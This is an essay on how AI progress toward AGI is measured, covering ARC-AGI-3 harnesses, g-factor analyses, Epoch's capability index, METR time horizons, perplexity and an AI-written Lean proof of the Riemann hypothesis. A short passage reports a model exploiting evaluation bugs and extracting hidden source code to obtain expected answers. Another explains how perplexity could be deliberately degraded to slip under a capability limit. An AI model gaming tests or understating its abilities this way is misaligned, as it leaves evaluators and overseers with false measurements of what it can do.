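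ARC Prize has also described the human baseline in two ways. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls it the "upper-median best human". The designers rank everyone who finished the level and take, for example, the third out of four or five, although the term sounds like it refers to an unusually good player. ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra calls the baseline the median among people who finished. The two descriptions nearly agree, because the third of five is the median and the third of four is the slower of the middle two.

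The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so a system can do better than most testers without scoring 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.43% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best leading model scored 0.5%. OpenAI's later models did much better on the hidden games:

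| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to find out why scores were so low in the spring. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low scores to failures by the models. A model would identify that an action rotated an object but not work out what the rotation was for. It would treat the game as if it were Tetris or Breakout and waste moves as a result. Sometimes it finished a level by luck and applied the wrong lesson to the next one.

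OpenAI attributed much of this to the standard harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its actions and brief notes, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record whenever it exceeded 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

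ARC Prize then began reporting results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which has the same two features. With it, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions on average. Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best run cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

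### The model or the whole system

Astra needed both a better model and a better harness to reach 99.9%. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Even with its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only partly right, because the harness accounts only for Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9%.

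Testing a model also always requires choosing some harness. ARC Prize originally said that its official leaderboard wouldn't use one, because a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task. But someone still had to decide what the model would remember between moves. Human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that keeps a model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison fairer.

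ARC Prize's objection is much stronger against harnesses built for particular games. Researchers at Duke University designed one around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. Chollet's definition suggests that anything a designer builds in to help with the test's tasks is a prior, so the system deserves less credit for the result. A general-purpose memory contains nothing about the games, so it shouldn't count against the system in the same way.

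Some harnesses fall in between. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one that has the model write its theory of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with Schema and 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary coding harness. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. Their experiments suggest that the harness contributed more than that implies. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system, but only 52% to 62% when they removed any one of its main parts. The harness gave the models a procedure for testing theories, which people work out for themselves.

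If models could design such harnesses themselves, it would matter less whether a result came from the model or the harness. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build a harness, use it on five games and revise it twice. The 27 resulting series of harnesses scored from zero to nearly the maximum, and revisions often failed to help on other games or lost abilities that earlier versions had. Astra has shown some of this skill. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and moving guards.

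The prize competition shows how much the rest of a system can matter when the starting model is the same. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) and *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) both describe systems that started from the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and ran on the same type of graphics processor for up to nine hours. Banwait's system scored 16.53 on the hidden games, and Frieder's scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The scores may not cover identical games, and Frieder also trained the model further, so software design alone doesn't explain the gap. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive.

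Whether to test a model or the whole system built around it depends on the question. A company choosing a product should test the whole system it would use. Someone comparing models needs to use the same harness for each, and the choice of harness can change the winner. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, although GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score overall. For a claim about AGI, it seems reasonable to test the whole system, as long as nobody designed any part of it with knowledge of the tasks.

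### Why the scores rose

Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from correcting a measurement that was too low. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the poor scores were a "fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory. This was partly true for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forgetting may also help explain ARC Prize's finding that earlier models finished levels without learning the game, because a player that forgets its reasoning after every move would often do the same.

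Banwait thinks the harness also handicapped models by giving them grids of numbers instead of pictures. When given numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions on the first level of one game without finishing it. When given an image, it needed 12 to 24. This is weak evidence because it comes from one trial on one level. ARC Prize denies that the number format is the limiting factor, pointing out that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with numbers once it had the right strategy.

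Poor measurement can't explain most of the rise, though, because scores in the standard harness went from 0.43% to 62.7% in less than six months. Part of that increase may come from better note-taking. Models in that harness carry information forward through notes, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise.

Another explanation is that developers optimised their models for the format. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) took this view of ARC-AGI-2, and a later update to the article reported that the startup Poetiq had scored 75% on the public puzzles by changing the prompt and code around GPT-5.2. Results on the next test, ARC-AGI-3, gave this view some support. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and in November Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%.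 If success on ARC-AGI-2 had reflected a general ability to handle new problems, the models should have scored higher on ARC-AGI-3. However, the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and memory, which may explain the low scores.

The same thing could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Its 25 public games have been available since March, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones. As Marcus complained, outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't rule this out.

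The best evidence of real generalisation comes from DiG-bench, a benchmark released in August 2026. It also has games with hidden rules, but presents them as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. The strongest model its designers tested won 71.4% of the games. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra, released a few weeks later, won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had little time to train Astra for DiG-bench, and practice on coloured grids would probably not have helped much with strings of letters.

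Astra's ability therefore seems to extend to at least one other kind of unfamiliar game. On Chollet's scale, this is more than local generalisation. But both benchmarks consist of small, self-contained worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win, so success on both is much weaker evidence of ability in work that has neither.

### Replacing each beaten test

ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI". It has begun work on ARC-AGI-4. A sceptic might object that no result could satisfy ARC Prize, because it responds to every success by designing a harder test.

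Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A single such task shows that a gap remains. If capable designers kept trying to create one and failed, that would be evidence that the gap had closed. Replacing beaten tests is a sensible way to look for the gap, and ARC Prize announced this approach in advance, so it hasn't changed its standard after the fact.

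It has also made predictions that could fail, and admitted when one did. Before the launch, its researchers expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve, but Astra needed fewer than people did. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines capable of adapting efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. Astra's result weakens the broader claim that people adapt to unfamiliar situations far more efficiently than machines, but it doesn't refute the January claim, since winning a game isn't innovation of that kind.

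Chollet's criterion has two weaknesses. It doesn't specify how long or how hard designers must try before concluding that designing such a test is impossible. The standard for "easy for ordinary people" has also become less strict. The two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles solved nearly all of them. A game could be included in ARC-AGI-3 even if only two of the ten people who tried it finished, and the average tester scored an estimated 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

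ARC-AGI-4 may stretch the criterion further. According to Faisal, ARC Prize hopes to release it in early 2027 and wants it to test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If most people couldn't do those tasks either, an AI's failure wouldn't be evidence of the gap that Chollet described. ARC Prize could largely answer this objection by publishing, before it tests any model, how many ordinary people succeed and what result would convince it that the gap had closed.

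## Putting ability on a single scale

Replacing each beaten test with a harder one keeps the tests useful, but it makes progress over several years hard to measure. GPT-5.6's very different scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 don't show how far ahead of GPT-4 it is, and averaging them would be meaningless.

Several groups have therefore tried to place every model on one scale, regardless of which tests it was given. That makes most sense if AI systems differ in how much they have of a single quantity. Height is a quantity of this kind, but athletic ability probably isn't, since a marathon runner and a weightlifter are each far better than the other at something, and there may be no answer to which of them is more athletic.

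### The general factor

Psychologists have argued about whether human ability can be put on a single scale since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, contributed to performance on all of them. In statistical terms, *g* is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

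One common way to extract it has three steps:

1. Give the same tests to many people, and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
2. Work out the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. This sum is called the first principal component, and the share of the total variation that it accounts for shows how strong the general factor is.

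If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, that share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, it is 4.6 / 10, or 46%. It would be 10% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they all ranked people identically.

For people the share is typically 40% to 60% (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The general factors from different sets of tests correlate with each other at above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance and educational results. But psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Other theories don't need a single cause. Each test may draw on many small abilities that overlap with those in other tests, or abilities may help one another develop during childhood. All of these would produce positive correlations, so the correlations can't show which is right.

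Krakauer applied the same method to AI, with models as the test-takers. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. Among the eight benchmarks with enough models in common, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, far more than is usual for people.

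The general factor seemed to weaken later. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

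Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise once some could reason at length before answering. Those models pulled ahead on problems that need a long search for a solution, while others did relatively well on problems that mostly need recall.

This is possible, but the last row has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Saturation could also explain some of the fall. When the best models all score close to the maximum, the differences between them are small and partly due to chance, which lowers the correlations.

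### Why models' scores rise together

Suppose a school tests children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed. The three scores will correlate strongly because older children are better at all three, and the first component will mostly measure age. Among children of the same age, the correlation between arithmetic and running would be much weaker.

Something similar probably inflates the general factor in AI. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so models are not independent draws from a population. The late models in the data are better than the early ones at everything. Newer models have usually also been larger and trained on more data. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers train them with the popular benchmarks in mind. Any of these could make scores rise together without a single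 underlying ability.

A much larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, covered 591 models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests seemed to measure acquired knowledge and skill more than the ability to solve new problems. A better way to separate ability from size and training would be to compare many models of similar size, date and training data, and see whether those that did better at mathematics still did better at everything else.

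A general factor also describes a group of models rather than how capable any one of them is. A hundred weak models could have a very strong general factor if the same ones consistently scored higher across tests. Krakauer concludes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", but that is a claim about correlations and doesn't mean the models are close to AGI.

If scores rise together, one number can summarise most of the differences between models, so the cause may not matter much in practice.

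### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It is called item-response theory, and it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* should be roughly:

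score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one whose difficulty nobody knows, and suppose that α is 1 for both. The scores are invented:

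| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| New model | not tested | 73% | 3 |

The old model's 50% on the easy benchmark puts its ability at 0, and the middle model's 88% puts its ability at 2. Since the middle model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. The new model's 73% on the hard benchmark then puts its ability one unit higher, at 3. The old and new models have no test in common, but we can compare them because the middle model took both tests. The formula also predicts that the new model should score about 95% on the easy benchmark, which somebody could check.

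With real data, a computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. The fit ignores release dates and computing power, so the upward trend in ability over time comes from the scores themselves.

The scale's zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The published index uses the same kind of scale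 with different numbers.

### What an equal step means

If the formula is right, each extra unit of ability on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. When α is 1, the factor is e, or about 2.7, so one unit takes a score from 50% to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%.

The units needn't be equal in any other sense. The unit from 88% to 95% might make a model reliable enough for a company to use without checking its work, while the unit from 50% to 73% makes no practical difference, or the reverse. No point on the scale marks human ability, let alone AGI, because the fit includes only AI models.

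Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a scale on which one more unit is always the same increase in capability. Without one, nobody can show that one improvement was twice as large as another, or that progress was exponential. This objection is strong against claims about the size of improvements in overall ability. It is weaker against claims about a specified quantity, such as the odds of passing a benchmark, and it doesn't prevent people from ranking models.

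The ranking can also depend on the task. Claude models did better than their overall ability would predict on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that the two developers optimised for different things. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any models have done well on them yet.

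A high position on the index says little about whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest index scores. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### METR's time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of time, which people already understand. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

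To find out how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt them under timed conditions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it estimates how long the task would take. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

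METR next fits a curve to each model's results. The probability that a model completes a task of length *t* is:

P(success) = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This formula has the same form as the one for the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

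Two models can have the same 50% horizon and very different reliability. Here are the success rates for two invented models, both with a 50% horizon of eight hours:

| Task length | Model with β = 1 | Model with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 37% |

The first model has an 80% horizon of two hours and the second only 30 minutes. The gap between a real model's 50% and 80% horizons can be even larger. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Someone who needs work to be right almost every time would want a 99% horizon, which on the same curve would be well under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

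Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human 27 hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. People often misread it as meaning that an AI can work alone for 27 hours, which METR's Thomas Kwa corrected in a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). A long list of short problems also doesn't count as a long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

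A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length made the tasks easy or hard for it.

The two scales agree fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for single benchmarks was 62%. The best-fitting conversion was:

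time horizon = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units a year is a straight line on the ability scale, but this formula converts it into a horizon that multiplies by about 7.6 each year. The same models can therefore appear to improve steadily or explosively, depending on the scale. This difference doesn't show whether progress has accelerated on either scale.

### How precise the horizons are

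In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, and the horizons of models that hadn't changed moved considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the old and new estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals:

| Model | Old task set | New task set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
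| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the same post, METR said that most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals and that it thought the new task set was better, though the set probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, which makes it hard to say exactly what the horizon is an estimate of.

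The longest tasks had the weakest data. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critique, pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where most of the frontier progress in 2025 took place. METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the 2026 set. That limit doesn't apply to the 27-hour figure, which comes from the new tasks, but comparing it with older horizons raises the same problem as any change of tasks.

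The choice of statistical method also matters more near the ceiling. Alexander Barry examined this in a METR (2026) research note, mostly using results from Opus 4.6. When he changed the results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones.

This happens because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks. When a model occasionally fails a very easy task, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which implies a better chance of success on tasks longer than any in the set. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled at the same time, so the model did look more reliable, as it should.

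Other reasonable choices also shifted the estimate:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the tasks that METR had published | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Treat every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for random error in the human times | Roughly 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

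Despite the 40% drop, which might suggest contamination, Barry thought the model's high scores on the published tasks looked legitimate, because it was especially good at that kind of optimisation problem. Anthropic also told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. Barry concluded that the choices he tried mostly lowered the estimates but kept them within METR's wide intervals, often a factor of two in each direction. He thought the statistics were a smaller source of uncertainty than the selection of tasks and the use of human time, which is a very imperfect guide to what is difficult for AI.

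Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that such attempts were more common than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness, and that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted them.

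The growth rate is much more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

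If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the time between doublings would stay the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times amounts to only about four months of progress. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR's strongest engineers tended to get the longest tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether they did.

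### Whether ten times longer is always the same improvement

METR's curve assumes that multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficulty rises with human time by fitting a flexible curve shared by all the systems.

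Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the time a task took people over most of the range, but was nearly flat between about two minutes and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, the new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's method did.

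They don't challenge the exponential growth itself. When they ignored hours and plotted each system's estimated ability in abstract units, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's chart may therefore be a good picture of relative ability at software tasks, even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading. The flat stretch is now far below the best models' horizons, but there is no guarantee that difficulty will rise steadily with length among tasks that take days or weeks. Future horizons could shoot up or stall because of the tasks, even if the pace of AI progress stays the same.

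### Work beyond software

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A horizon measured on those tasks may not hold for other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined.

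A time horizon may hardly make sense in some fields, because the measure depends on AI doing worse at tasks that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time and AI success were only weakly related for questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If AI fails ten-minute tasks about as often as ten-hour ones, the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends largely on which tasks someone happened to choose.

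Even in software, work can pass an automatic test and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR's November update added open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

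In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are Naam's conversions of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's measurements, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. These problems could change the ratios a lot, but they would have to be very large to eliminate a more than thirtyfold difference.

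METR answers most of this criticism by saying that it never claimed otherwise. It says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because few jobs consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score. The people it times are also new to each task, so they resemble a new hire or a freelancer more than an employee who knows the project. Kwa wrote in January that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support, though he still believed the core results. That is a fair defence of METR, but it leaves little support for treating a time horizon as a measure of progress toward AGI, which by definition covers much more than software.

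### Perplexity

The index and the time horizon both depend on the choice of tasks, but perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, does not require any. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that would change over time. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, The Next Web reported.

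A language model reads text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the probabilities it gave to the *N* pieces that actually came next were *p*₁ to *p*_N, its perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

Suppose a model gave the next three pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every piece with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

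Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, testers don't have to write an answer key or time engineers, and they can avoid contamination by using text published after the model's training. But the number depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so comparing models from different companies requires some adjustment. Equal steps are also no easier to interpret than on the other scales, since a fall from 4 to 3 doesn't correspond to any particular new ability.

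Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought the measure would be easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at tasks such as writing proofs or programs without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

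Perplexity would be especially easy to game under a limit, because a company would want its model to look worse than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8, which is a perplexity of 1.25 for that word. If the company averaged the model's probabilities with a nearly even spread over tens of thousands of words, the correct word's probability would fall to about 0.4 and the perplexity would double to about 2.5. The correct word would still be the model's first choice, so the model's answers could stay the same.

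The ARC-AGI-3 results support Kaplan's broader point. The two harness settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score did not change the model, so its perplexity stayed the same.

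## Evidence from outside the tests

Results in the real world avoid some of the problems with tests. If an AI proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it can't have copied the proof from its training data. If a company pays for work and then uses it, the work met a real need, which a test score can't show.

Real-world results have other weaknesses, though. People publicise successes and seldom mention failed attempts, whereas a benchmark score includes both. A person may have supplied the key idea. Conditions also vary between cases, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement came from a better model, better tools or more human help.

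### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026, and these proofs are probably the hardest evidence for sceptics to dismiss. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

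and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 4.4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 10^51, so roughly the first 46 digits are right. Alpöge's proof also covers the same question for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

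Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no written paper. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?** Yes. It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, and experts had vetted it.
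2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several others that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

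The third question guards against an AI that changes a definition so that the "theorem" becomes trivial. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and six checkers accepted that version too.

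The result is therefore about as certain as evidence of AI ability gets. It is less clear how well people understand the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the November draft still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove, and took some of its steps from the Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a related warning about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose Lean proof did not match the written one. A Lean check shows that a theorem is true, but it may not show whether an AI can explain why.

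### What Alpöge contributed

Marcus objected that Claude had needed months of guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which gives some idea of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a much simpler "toy" problem, and he steered Claude to the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish mathematicians.

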